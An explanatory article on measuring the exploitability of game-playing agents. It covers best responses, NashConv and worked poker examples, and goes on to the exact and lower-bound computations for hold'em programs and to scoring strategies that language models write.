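# Measuring the exploitability of AI agents in strategic interactions

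## What exploitability measures

Exploitability is a game-theoretic measure of how much a fixed strategy loses to its worst-case opponent. A player with zero exploitability has no weakness that an opponent could profit from. Computer poker researchers adopted the measure to test their programs, some of which won matches despite being highly exploitable. More recently, Kempinski, Gemp and colleagues (2025) used it in *Game of Thoughts* to compare strategies that a language model produced for auctions and resource-allocation games.

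### Games and strategies

A game is any situation in which two or more players choose actions that together determine each player's payoff. Rock-paper-scissors, a hand of poker and a sealed-bid auction are all games in this sense. Game theorists model chance events, such as dealing cards or rolling dice, as moves by an extra player who acts with probabilities set by the rules.

In many games, players have private information. A poker player sees her own cards and the betting but not her opponent's cards. She can't distinguish between positions that differ only in the opponent's cards, so she has to treat them the same way. Chess has no private information because both players see the whole board.

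A strategy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every situation a player can face. Machine-learning papers call it a policy. A poker strategy has to cover hands and betting sequences that may never come up in a year of play. An agent (the program or person playing) that alternates between the two seats at a poker table needs a separate strategy for each seat, as Johanson, Waugh and colleagues point out in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (2011).

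A player using a mixed strategy chooses at random, with set probabilities, between two or more actions. Players randomize because an opponent who can predict their actions can profit from it. *Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) gives two examples from economics: random sales keep rivals and shoppers from anticipating a shop's prices, and random audits deter tax evasion. When players randomize, or the game itself involves chance, as when cards are dealt, the result of any single play depends partly on luck. Game theorists therefore work with expected payoffs, which are averages over all the outcomes that chance and the players' randomizing could produce.

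The standard theory of exploitability covers two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum, and so is two-player poker if the house takes no fee. In a general-sum game, such as a negotiation, both players can gain or lose together, and exploitability is harder to define.

### Best responses, equilibrium and the value of a game

A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a fixed opponent. It never needs to be random. A random strategy's payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the actions it mixes, so it cannot exceed the highest of them.

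A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every finite game has at least one, provided that players may randomize. In two-player zero-sum games equilibria have a further property that the whole theory of exploitability depends on. Suppose that player 1 has to announce her strategy before player 2 picks a reply. She will choose the strategy whose worst case is least bad. Now suppose that player 2 has to announce first. One might expect player 1 to do better in this second arrangement, but if both may use mixed strategies her expected payoff comes out exactly the same:

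v₁ = max over σ₁ of min over σ₂ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂) = min over σ₂ of max over σ₁ of u₁(σ₁, σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two players' strategies, and u₁ is player 1's expected payoff. The game value is v₁ for player 1 and −v₁ for player 2. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy earns at least their game value on average against any opponent. This guarantee does not extend to general-sum games or games with three or more players.

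Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of the guarantee. In the notation of Johanson and colleagues, the exploitability of player 1's strategy is

ε₁(σ₁) = v₁ − u₁(σ₁, b₂(σ₁))

where b₂(σ₁) is player 2's best response to σ₁. In words, it is the game value minus the agent's payoff against its best response. Subtracting the game value matters in games that favour one seat, because a player in the worse seat loses something even with perfect play, and that loss is no fault of the strategy.

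The value of a large game is often unknown. Johanson and colleagues avoided this problem in poker by having the agent play both seats equally often. One seat's value is the negative of the other's, so the two values cancel. The agent's exploitability is then the average of what a best response wins against it in the two seats, which can be calculated without first solving the game.

### A worked example

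In rock-paper-scissors, suppose a win scores 1, a loss scores -1 and a tie scores 0. The rules are the same for both players, so the game value is 0. An example agent plays rock 50% of the time, paper 25% and scissors 25%.

| Opponent | Agent wins | Agent loses | Agent's average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
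| Uniformly random | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |

Always playing paper is the best response, and the agent loses 0.25 a round to it. Its exploitability is 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25.

The same reasoning covers every strategy in the game. If an agent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, an opponent who always plays paper wins r − s per round on average, one who always plays rock wins s − p, and one who always plays scissors wins p − r. The agent's exploitability is the largest of these. It is zero only if r ≤ s ≤ p ≤ r, so all three probabilities must equal one third. Uniformly random play is therefore the only unexploitable strategy. Any deterministic agent, such as one that always plays rock, has an exploitability of 1, the maximum. This is why *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and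 colleagues, 2023) describes the incentive to randomize in this game as large.

### NashConv and the different figures that papers report

Researchers use NashConv to measure how far a set of strategies, one per player, is from equilibrium. It is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other players' strategies stay fixed.

NashConv(σ) = Σᵢ [ uᵢ(bᵢ(σ₋ᵢ), σ₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ) ]

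Here σ is the set of all players' strategies, and σ₋ᵢ is the same set without player i's. NashConv is zero at a Nash equilibrium and positive everywhere else. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' current payoffs cancel in the sum, so NashConv equals the exploitability of player 1's strategy plus that of player 2's.

The gain available to one player can reflect a weakness in the other player's strategy. Suppose the rock-heavy agent from the table meets a uniformly random player. The agent cannot gain by switching, since every strategy breaks even against uniform play, but the uniform player could gain 0.25 by switching to paper. NashConv is therefore 0.25, and all of it comes from the uniform player's available gain, even though the weakness is in the agent's strategy.

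Papers differ in which of these quantities they call "exploitability". *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a widely used software library of games, divides NashConv by the number of players, and *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same average. *ApproxED* (2023) uses "exploitability" and "NashConv" as synonyms, and *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022) also uses "exploitability" for the sum over both players. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) computes a separate figure for each player. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) uses the maximum over players. It extends the term to multiplayer games, while noting that the term traditionally applies only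 to two-player zero-sum games.

The rock-heavy agent shows how much the choice matters:

| Figure reported | Agent in both seats | Agent against a uniformly random player |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over players (NashConv) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average over players | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Maximum over players | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The agent's own exploitability | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The agent is the same in all of these cells. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), which reports attempts to reproduce published results, had to convert results to one scale before comparing them because some of the original papers gave exploitability and others gave NashConv. Definitions of the related term "ε-Nash equilibrium" also differ. *OpenSpiel* requires that no single player can gain more than ε, while *Last-Iterate Convergence* requires that the players' gains add up to no more than ε.

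*Game of Thoughts* (Kempinski et al.) gives an exploitability formula for one player, but as written it measures how much that player could gain by changing strategy while the opponent's strategy stays fixed. This matches the definition above when both players use the same strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game, but the two can differ in other cases.

### Averages, strong rivals and worst opponents

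As the rock-heavy agent shows, neither an agent's average results nor a match against one strong rival measures its worst-case performance.

The agent's average payoff depends on its opponents. Against ten opponents, of whom eight always play scissors, one always plays rock and one always plays paper, it earns an average of 0.175 a round and looks like a good player. If eight always play paper, one rock and one scissors, it loses an average of 0.175 a round. *Modular Discovery* makes the general point that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which exploit those opponents' peculiar flaws while remaining vulnerable themselves.

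A match against one strong opponent can be just as uninformative. The rock-heavy agent breaks even against the uniformly random player, which is unexploitable, but so does an agent that always plays rock. Breaking even against a perfect opponent in rock-paper-scissors is therefore no evidence that an agent is hard to exploit. The rock-heavy agent's loss of 0.25 shows up only in a search for the opponent that beats it by the most. In poker, a match against an equilibrium opponent is more informative, because that opponent profits from some kinds of mistake, though not all.

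Johanson and colleagues observe that tournaments are by far the most common way of evaluating game-playing programs, and that their results can be hard to interpret. The results are noisy, and they can be cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each move beats one other and no ranking makes sense. They are also relative to the field, so one new entrant can reorder the whole table. Exploitability is absolute because it compares the agent with the game value, which depends only on the rules and not on who else is competing. Zero always means that no opponent can push the agent's average payoff below the game value. Kempinski and colleagues report exploitability next to head-to-head payoffs for this reason. However, the scale is absolute only within one game. An exploitability of 0.25 in rock-paper-scissors, where nobody can lose more than 1 a round, has no direct equivalent in poker.

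An unexploitable agent does not necessarily earn much. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to play uniformly at random, which scores zero on average against any opponent, even one who always chooses rock. A player who noticed that pattern and switched to paper would win every round, but would then be fully exploitable by scissors. Lanctot and colleagues give this tradeoff as the reason to report both earnings and exploitability. In their view, a good agent should earn well against the opponents it meets and also withstand a "nemesis" whose only aim is to reduce its return.

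### A fixed strategy, and an opponent who knows it

The best response in the formula is chosen by a hypothetical opponent who knows the probability of each action the agent might take in every situation that could arise. She does not see the agent's hidden cards or know the outcomes of its random choices in advance. If she knew those outcomes, even uniform play would lose every round.

Real opponents usually know less and have to learn as they play. In rock-paper-scissors they can learn quickly. Over 100 rounds the rock-heavy agent will play rock about 50 times and scissors about 25. Chance typically shifts that gap by only about 8, so an attentive opponent will probably have settled on paper by then. Learning is slow in poker because most of its many situations never recur. Johanson and colleagues thought an adversary without prior knowledge of the complete strategy was unlikely to win the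 full amount from even the least exploitable program in their study. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) adds that adversaries with limited access to an agent may not realistically be able to probe its behaviour at all. Exploitability is a ceiling on how far the agent's average can fall below the game value, but a poor forecast of what the agent will lose to an ordinary opponent.

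The strategy also has to stay fixed between the measurement and the match, though it can include rules for reacting to events. In the benchmark of Lanctot and colleagues, 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors form one long game, and a program's rule for responding to earlier rounds is a strategy with its own exploitability. But if an agent retrains or rewrites its instructions after every game, its measured exploitability describes a version that may no longer be playing.

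### The chess objection

Exploitability is a worst-case measure that doesn't reflect how hard the worst case is to find. For example, a chess program that plays superbly but always loses to one particular line of moves is as exploitable as one that resigns every game immediately. A best response beats both every time, so both have the maximum possible exploitability, even though hardly any human would ever beat the first and a child could beat the second.

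The objection applies most strongly to deterministic agents in games without private information. An opponent who finds a winning line against such an agent can repeat it move for move in every game. If the agent varied its play so that the opponent could reach that line in only one game out of ten, the exploit would be worth much less.

One reply is that the effort needed to find an exploit is also informative, and an experiment by Timbers and colleagues supports this. They trained a learning program to beat two strategies in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game with a six-card deck. One strategy always folded, losing one chip a hand. The other came from an equilibrium-finding algorithm stopped after seven iterations. Their exact exploitabilities are 1 and 1.01, so always folding is marginally better by this measure. However, the unfinished equilibrium strategy was considerably harder for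 the program to exploit.

This is a sensible answer, but the effort depends on who is searching. A different learning algorithm or a human expert might find the same weakness sooner or later than this algorithm did. A measure of effort therefore lacks the independence from particular opponents that made exploitability attractive. The evidence also comes from a single pair of strategies in a toy game. Timbers and colleagues do not offer a formula for combining the two considerations. They regard head-to-head results and exploitability as complementary, and leave practitioners to decide how realistic the worst case is for their agent.

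### Language-model agents and the opponents who study them

The well-informed opponent is more realistic for some agents than for others. A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly sampling the next word or piece of a word. A language-model agent is a language model plus the prompt, settings, memory and tools it acts with. Businesses already have to deal with agents that search, text and shop for people, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026).

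Such an agent's sampling is usually random, so the same prompt can lead to different actions. The agent doesn't store a list of its probabilities of bidding, bluffing or conceding in each situation. Kempinski and colleagues give a model the same prompt many times and treat the frequencies of its answers as a mixed strategy. A different prompt may well produce different frequencies, so the prompt has to count as part of the agent.

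A popular language model's strategy is probably easier for opponents to learn than that of a poker program whose code is kept private. Foster argues that people who delegate decisions to the same model may inherit the same strategic biases, so experience against one person's agent could help an opponent beat another's. For example, a seller who haggles once with each of a thousand buyers would learn little about any one buyer, but if the same model bargains for all of them, the seller has in effect played it a thousand times. Wider adoption then makes a model's weaknesses both easier to learn and more profitable to know. Foster leaves open whether the biases persist across deployments, where prompts and tools may differ, and whether opponents who adapt actually learn to exploit them.

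## Calculating the best response exactly

The most direct way to measure exploitability is to compute the best response and see how much it wins. A computer can do this by working through every position the game can reach. This is easy for toy games, but until 2011 researchers thought it infeasible for the kinds of poker people play.

### Walking the game tree

A game tree shows everything that can happen in a game. It starts at the root and branches at every deal of the cards and every choice by a player, and each path through it ends in a payoff. An information set is a group of positions that look the same to a player. For the responder (the hypothetical opponent who plays the best response), the positions in a set differ only in the agent's hidden cards.

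Johanson and colleagues describe the standard calculation, which runs as follows:

1. Follow each path down from the root, multiplying together the probabilities of the chance events and of the agent's actions. The product is the reach probability. It leaves out the responder's own actions because she is free to choose them.
2. At the end of each path, multiply the responder's payoff by the reach probability. Add up the results for all the positions that she can't tell apart.
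3. Work back up towards the root. Where the responder acts, keep the action with the highest total. Where chance or the agent acts, add the branches together.

The value at the root is the best response's expected payoff, and the actions kept on the way up are the best response itself. The addition in step 2 must come before the choice in step 3, because a responder who picked the best action separately for each hidden card would in effect be seeing the agent's hand. The calculation would then overstate the agent's exploitability.

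### A worked example in Kuhn poker

Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), solved a form of poker small enough to work through by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player antes one chip and receives one card. The first player either checks or bets one chip. If the first player checks, the second player can check, which ends the betting, or bet one chip, in which case the first player must call or fold. If the first player bets, the second player must call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. The winner gains two chips if there was a bet and a call, and one chip otherwise.

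Suppose the agent is the first player. It always bets the king and checks the jack and queen. If the opponent then bets, it folds the jack and calls with the queen two times in three. This would be one of the equilibrium strategies that Kuhn found if the agent also bet the jack one time in three as a bluff, but it never bluffs.

Each of the six possible deals has a probability of 1/6. The responder sees only her own card and the agent's first action:

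| Responder's card | Agent's first action | Cards the agent could hold | Best action | Contribution to her average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Check | Queen | Check or bet (equal) | −1/6 |
| Jack | Bet | King | Fold | −1/6 |
| Queen | Check | Jack | Check or bet (equal) | +1/6 |
| Queen | Bet | King | Fold | −1/6 |
| King | Check | Jack or queen | Bet | +4/9 |
| King | Bet | None | Never arises | 0 |

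She is unsure of the agent's card only when she holds the king and the agent checks. Checking would win one chip whether the agent holds the jack or the queen, which contributes 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. If she bets, she wins one chip when the agent holds the jack, because it folds. When the agent holds the queen, she wins two chips if it calls and one if it folds, an average of 5/3. Betting contributes 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 5/3 = 4/9, so she bets.

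The contributions add up to 1/9 of a chip per hand. The second player's game value is 1/18, so the agent's exploitability is 1/9 − 1/18 = 1/18.

A match against an equilibrium opponent would not reveal this weakness. Kuhn showed that the second player has only one equilibrium strategy. It plays the king as the best response does, bluffs with the jack one time in three after a check, and calls a bet with the queen one time in three. The next table compares what the two opponents win, on average, in each deal:

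| Agent's card | Opponent's card | What happens | Best response wins | Equilibrium opponent wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | Both check | +1 | +1 |
| Jack | King | Agent checks, then folds to a bet | +1 | +1 |
| Queen | Jack | Agent checks; opponent checks or bluffs | −1 | −1 |
| Queen | King | Agent checks, then calls a bet two times in three | +5/3 | +5/3 |
| King | Jack | Agent bets; opponent folds | −1 | −1 |
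| King | Queen | Agent bets; only the equilibrium opponent ever calls | −1 | −4/3 |
| **Average** | | | **+1/9** | **+1/18** |

The results differ only in the last deal. The equilibrium opponent sometimes calls with the queen because a normal player might be bluffing. This agent never bluffs, so those calls only lose chips, and the best response always folds the queen.

The equilibrium opponent wins an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand from this agent, the same as it would win from a perfect agent. Because of how the opponent mixes calls and folds, a first player holding the jack loses one chip on average whether it bluffs or checks, so the agent loses nothing by never bluffing. Never bluffing is a mistake in frequency, which only an opponent that adapts can exploit.

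### Making the calculation feasible for hold'em

Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is a two-player poker game with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Each player holds two private cards, and they share up to five public ones. The game has about 9 × 10¹⁷ states. The standard tree walk visits each state once, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. Johanson and colleagues cut this to just over a day on 72 processors, and their answers are exact apart from rounding by the computer.

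The largest speedup came from reordering the calculation. The probability that the agent would bet with each of its possible hands doesn't depend on what the responder holds, but the standard walk looks these probabilities up again for each of the responder's hands, of which there can be up to 1,326. Johanson and colleagues instead walked a smaller tree containing only public information. At each point they looked up the agent's probabilities once and used them to value all of the responder's hands together. They estimate that this made the calculation about 110 times faster.

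They also found a faster way to value hands at the end of play. Comparing every hand of one player with every hand of the other takes about a million comparisons. In the faster method, the computer first sorts the hands by strength, then moves up the list, keeping running totals of the probability that the agent's hand is weaker or stronger. It then corrects for pairs of hands that could not occur together because they share a card. This method was 7.7 times faster and gave identical values.

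Merging positions that differ only in the naming of suits made the tree 21.5 times smaller. This shortcut is valid only if the agent plays equivalent hands identically. A poker program can be built to do so, but a language model might play the same hand differently in hearts and in spades. Finally, the researchers split the remaining work into 24,570 pieces that the processors could solve in parallel.

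### Exploitability of the competition programs

Poker researchers report results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/h). The big blind is the larger of the game's two forced bets. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/h, and a professional's rule of thumb is that a strong player should aim to win at least 50 mbb/h.

Johanson and colleagues measured the exploitability of seven programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, with the cooperation of their developers. It ranged from 135 mbb/h for a version of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean to 422 mbb/h for Littlerock. A perfectly informed opponent would therefore have won more than half as much from Littlerock as from a player who folded every hand.

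This was hard to see from the match results. Rockhopper, the top-ranked program, beat the least exploitable version of Hyperborean by about 3 mbb/h, yet its exploitability was 300 mbb/h, more than twice that version's. PULPO, at 399 mbb/h, won the event that rewarded total winnings against the field. Its developers had accepted a weaker worst case in exchange for better results against weak opponents, so its high exploitability was expected. The other six programs were designed to approximate an unexploitable strategy.

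### Why a finer abstraction may not help

Limit hold'em was too large for the competitors to solve directly, so they grouped similar hands together to make a smaller game, called an abstraction, and used its solution in the real game. Finer groupings don't always give less exploitable strategies. In 2009, Kevin Waugh and others found that refining an abstraction of a toy poker game sometimes made the resulting strategy much more exploitable. This can happen because an equilibrium of the smaller game is safe only against opponents who are confined to the same groupings, while a real opponent can tell all of her hands apart.

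Johanson and colleagues were the first who could measure whether the problem also affected hold'em. They tried four ways of grouping hands, and in each case larger abstractions produced less exploitable strategies, with diminishing returns. The counterexamples therefore seem to be uncommon at this scale.

A different problem did appear as the solving algorithm ran for longer. Its strategy kept getting closer to equilibrium in the abstraction, but in the real game its exploitability fell quickly at first and then began a slow, steady rise. Johanson and colleagues call this overfitting, by analogy with a machine-learning model that improves on its training data while getting worse on new data. When they paid winners a 4% bonus in the abstraction, the strategy's exploitability in the real game fell from 267 to 261 mbb/h, even though the bonus made the abstract game's payoffs slightly wrong.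 They suggest the bonus may mask some of the errors that abstraction introduces, but they don't claim to have explained the improvement.

### Cepheus and the meaning of "essentially solved"

*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of a 2015 article in *Science*, describes Cepheus, a program that avoided abstraction. Its strategy covers the full game, which has 3.19 × 10¹⁴ decision points. The researchers computed the strategy with an algorithm called CFR+, which repeatedly plays the game against itself. At every decision point, it keeps a tally of how much better each action would have done and shifts towards the actions with the highest tallies. The computation took 68.5 days on a cluster of 200 machines, equivalent to 900 years on a single processor core.

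The team used the accelerated method of Johanson and colleagues to measure Cepheus's exploitability as 0.986 mbb/h. They also put tight limits on the game's value to the dealer. It is at least 87.7 mbb/h, because Cepheus is guaranteed to win that much on average as the dealer, and at most 89.7 mbb/h, because Cepheus loses no more than that on average in the other seat.

A game is "weakly solved" when someone has found a strategy that earns at least the game value against any opponent. Cepheus falls slightly short, so Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially weakly solved" and tie the word "essentially" to a human lifetime. They imagine someone who plays the perfect counter-strategy for 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years. The result of a single hand typically varies by about 5 big blinds. The smallest average advantage that this person could establish with 95%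 confidence is therefore

1.64 × 5 / √(200 × 12 × 365 × 70) ≈ 0.001 big blinds per hand

or about 1 mbb/h. Cepheus is just under that threshold. The perfect opponent would still make a profit on average, but Cepheus would have about a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead after the whole 70 years. "Essentially solved" is thus a statement about how hard the remaining weakness would be to detect from results.

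The team then played Cepheus against older programs, for a million pairs of hands each:

| Program | Exploitability (mbb/h) | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 235.3 | 22.2 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 ± 2.6 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 135.4 | 10.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 ± 2.4 |
| CFR-BR (2012) | 37.1 | 9.2 ± 2.6 |

As in the Kuhn example, a near-perfect opponent won much less than a best response would. Hyperborean 2009 was nearly twice as exploitable as Polaris 2008 but lost slightly less to Cepheus. Its designers had used a much finer abstraction, and Bowling and colleagues attribute the rise in exploitability to solving that abstraction in separate fragments. The 2011 study had reported that the exploitability of Alberta's programs fell consistently between 2007 and 2010, but it omitted the 2009 entry.

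CFR-BR and Hyperborean 2011 used the same abstraction, but the CFR-BR algorithm searched for the strategy in it that was least exploitable in the real game, rather than the abstraction's own equilibrium. This cut exploitability by almost two-thirds, so most of Hyperborean 2011's weakness came from the choice of strategy, not the coarseness of the groupings.

### What the calculation requires

The exact method works only for a finite game and a fixed strategy, and the tester must know the probability of every action in every information set. The game must also be small enough to traverse. No-limit hold'em, in which players choose their own bet sizes, is far too large.

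An agent's action probabilities are easy to get when it stores its strategy as a table, but harder when it works out each action during play. Bowling and colleagues could not measure the exploitability of PsOpti4, a poker program from 2003, because it acted too slowly for the calculation to be practical.

Language-model agents have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Suppose a model answers one question at a time, takes one second per answer, and needs only one answer to reveal its probabilities at an information set. Kuhn poker, which has 12 information sets, would take 12 seconds. A two-player version of liar's dice with one die each has 24,576 information sets and would take about seven hours. Limit hold'em would take ten million years. In practice, one answer isn't enough, because it shows only one action and not the probabilities behind it.

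### Scoring programs that language models write

A language model can also write a program that plays the game in its place. The program is usually much faster than the model, and a tester can read it, run it as often as necessary and be sure it stays the same. Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, asked models to write poker bots and ranked them in a six-player round-robin tournament, which Claude 4 Sonnet's bots won. In small two-player games, a tester can also calculate such a program's exploitability.

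Zun Li and colleagues did this in September 2026 in *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models*. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to write and revise programs that choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and favours the moves that turn out well. An evolutionary system compiled the new versions, tested them in matches and gave the more successful ones back to the model for further changes. Each run evaluated about 6,400 programs and would have cost about $5,400 at public prices.

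The programs combined a general search procedure, which evolved across 50 games, with knowledge about a particular game: which moves to try first, how good a position is, and which hidden cards or dice the opponent is likely to have. The selection did not use exploitability, so exploitability served as an independent test.

A search program has no stored table of probabilities, so Li and colleagues had to build one. They ran the search 20 times at every information set and averaged how often it explored each move. In liar's dice this meant almost half a million searches for each version of the program. They then calculated an exact best response to the resulting table. These are their results with 1,000 simulations per move, averaged over the two seats:

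| Player | Kuhn poker | Leduc poker | Liar's dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random | 0.458 | 2.374 | 0.781 |
| Standard tree search | 0.170 | 1.517 | 0.570 |
| Evolved search procedure only | 0.124 | 0.952 | 0.566 |
| Same, plus evolved move preferences and position values | 0.151 | 0.907 | 0.475 |
| Same, plus evolved guesses about hidden cards or dice | 0.129 | 1.207 | 0.570 |
| Equilibrium-finding algorithm (CFR), 100 iterations | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.022 |

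The evolved search procedure was clearly less exploitable than standard search in both poker games. At this number of simulations, the difference in liar's dice was too small to distinguish from chance.

All of the search programs were still many times more exploitable than a briefly trained equilibrium-finding algorithm. In Leduc poker, standard search scores 1.517, which makes it more exploitable than always folding, which scores 1. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the search becoming more deterministic, and so easier to exploit, as the number of simulations grows. The search also plans each simulation as if the hidden cards were visible, so it doesn't learn to balance bluffs with strong hands.

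The evolved guesses about hidden cards rely on an opponent's actions revealing something about her hand. According to Li and colleagues, this worked against the opponents the programs met during evolution, but a best response can exploit it by playing deceptively. In the table, the guesses appear to do substantial harm in Leduc poker, although results there varied widely between runs. Averaged over all versions and search lengths, the guesses raised exploitability by only 0.059 in Leduc poker and 0.021 in liar's dice, and lowered it slightly in Kuhn poker. The evidence that the guesses gave no protection against a worst-case opponent is stronger than the evidence that they did harm.

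These scores are exact for the tables but only approximate for the programs, because twenty searches give only an estimate of a program's average behaviour. The tables also describe a player who picks moves at random in proportion to how often the search explored them. A version that always played the most-explored move would be a different strategy and could have a different exploitability. Li and colleagues put the practical limit of their approach at about 100,000 information states, far fewer than in limit hold'em, where researchers could rely on stored strategies and shortcuts designed for poker.

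### The program and the model that wrote it

We can learn little about a model from the exploitability of a program it wrote. In the study by Li and colleagues, the same model and procedure produced programs of very different quality. When they combined standard search with the evolved game knowledge from separate runs, using 100 simulations per move, the 95% confidence interval for average exploitability in Leduc poker ran from 0.76 to 1.95. Each score reflects both Gemini's coding and the evolutionary selection, and doesn't measure how Gemini would play if asked directly for a move.

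The distinction matters even more when the model can revise its program between games. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had pairs of agents based on the model Kimi K2 write Python programs to play against each other. One game was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. After the programs played ten rounds, each agent saw the other's code and could rewrite its own. This cycle ran ten times. Another model, GPT-4o, judged how each new program related to the opponent's previous one and classed only 9.9% of the strategic responses as independent of the opponent's program.

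Each of these programs is a fixed strategy. If a program considers only the moves played so far, a tester can calculate the best response to it exactly, because a ten-round prisoner's dilemma has only about 350,000 possible histories. The result would not be exploitability in the usual sense, since both players can gain. It would also hold only until the program is next rewritten, since the rewrite might remove the weakness or introduce a worse one.

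The programs in this study could also read the opponent's code during play, which violates the requirement that the game be finite. A strategy must then assign an action to each possible opposing program, and there is no limit to how many programs someone could write. Scoring the model itself runs into the same obstacle, because a tester would need the probability of each program the model might write in reply to each program it might see.

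Access to a program's code also doesn't guarantee that a reader will understand how it plays. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave models the code of 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent who always cooperates. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names and comments were hidden. Models were less accurate on programs that act at random. Newer models would probably do better, but running the program shows directly whether it cooperates, and a best-response calculation shows how much an opponent could win, which is a harder question.

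## Finding a lower bound by local search

The version of no-limit hold'em used in computer competitions has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for an exact best-response calculation. However, if an opponent wins a certain average amount from a program, playing both seats equally often, the program's exploitability is at least that amount. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, describe a way to build such an opponent with little computation. Their method, local best response, looks one action ahead and uses a rule of thumb for everything after that.

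### How the responder chooses an action

The responder in this method is a computer program with access to the agent's strategy but not its cards. A 52-card deck has 1,326 possible two-card hands, or 1,225 after removing the responder's own two cards. At the start, all 1,225 are equally likely.

Each time the agent acts, the responder updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the agent would take that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose the agent always raises with a pair of aces but raises only one time in ten with a seven and a two. After a raise, the aces are ten times as likely, relative to the seven and two, as they were before. Poker players call the resulting set of probabilities the agent's range.

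When its own turn comes, the responder takes these steps:

1. Deal out every possible combination of the public cards still to come, and average its chance of winning against the agent's range. Call this w.
2. Value a call (or a check, if there is nothing to call) at w × pot − (1 − w) × c, where c is the number of chips needed to call.
3. For each bet size b, look up how often the agent would fold each of its possible hands. This gives the overall probability of a fold, f, and a new range made up of the hands that would continue. Work out the chance of winning against that new range, w′.
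4. Value the bet using the formula below.
5. Choose the action with the highest value. Folding has a value of zero, so fold if nothing else is worth more.

V(b) = f × pot + (1 − f) × [w′ × (pot + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)]

The first term is what the responder wins when the agent folds. The second covers when the agent calls, assuming both sides then check until the end.

For example, suppose the pot holds 100 chips, there is nothing to call, and the responder has an even chance of winning. Checking is worth 50 chips. If the responder bets 100, the agent folds 60% of the time and otherwise calls with stronger hands, against which the responder wins only 30% of the time. The bet is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (0.3 × 200 − 0.7 × 100) = 56 chips, so the responder bets.

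### Why the winnings are a lower bound

These valuations are often wrong, because real agents raise and bet again in later rounds. The errors do not invalidate the test, because the valuations only guide the responder's choices. The tester deals real hands, lets the two programs play them out, and reports the responder's average winnings.

The responder follows the rules of poker and never sees the agent's cards, so on average it can't win more than a best response would. A poor valuation makes the responder play worse, which can only lower the estimate. The estimate can be too high only because of luck over a limited number of hands, which the tester can express as a margin of error.

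### The 2016 competition programs

The top three programs in the 2016 Annual Computer Poker Competition were Baby Tartanian8, Slumbot and Act1. The winning margin in each match between them was less than 24 mbb/h, so they looked almost equally good.

Lisý and Bowling tested Slumbot and Act1 with their developers' help, along with two earlier entries from the University of Alberta. They left out the winner because its developers could not support the test before the paper's deadline. All four programs had solved an abstraction of the game that grouped hands and allowed only a few bet sizes. Each result comes from 50,000 deals, and the two sides played each deal twice, switching seats, to reduce the effect of luck.

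The researchers varied which bets the responder could consider and in which of the four betting rounds. The largest menu had 56 bet sizes, running from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot, plus all-in. In some tests the responder simply checked or called through the first two rounds. The table shows its winnings in mbb/h, with 95% margins of error between 47 and 163:

| Bets the responder could make | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
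|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold, check or call only) | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 sizes, all rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| The program's own bet sizes, last two rounds | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

After allowing for chance, every program was exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/h. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/h, so each program would do better against its worst-case opponent by always folding.

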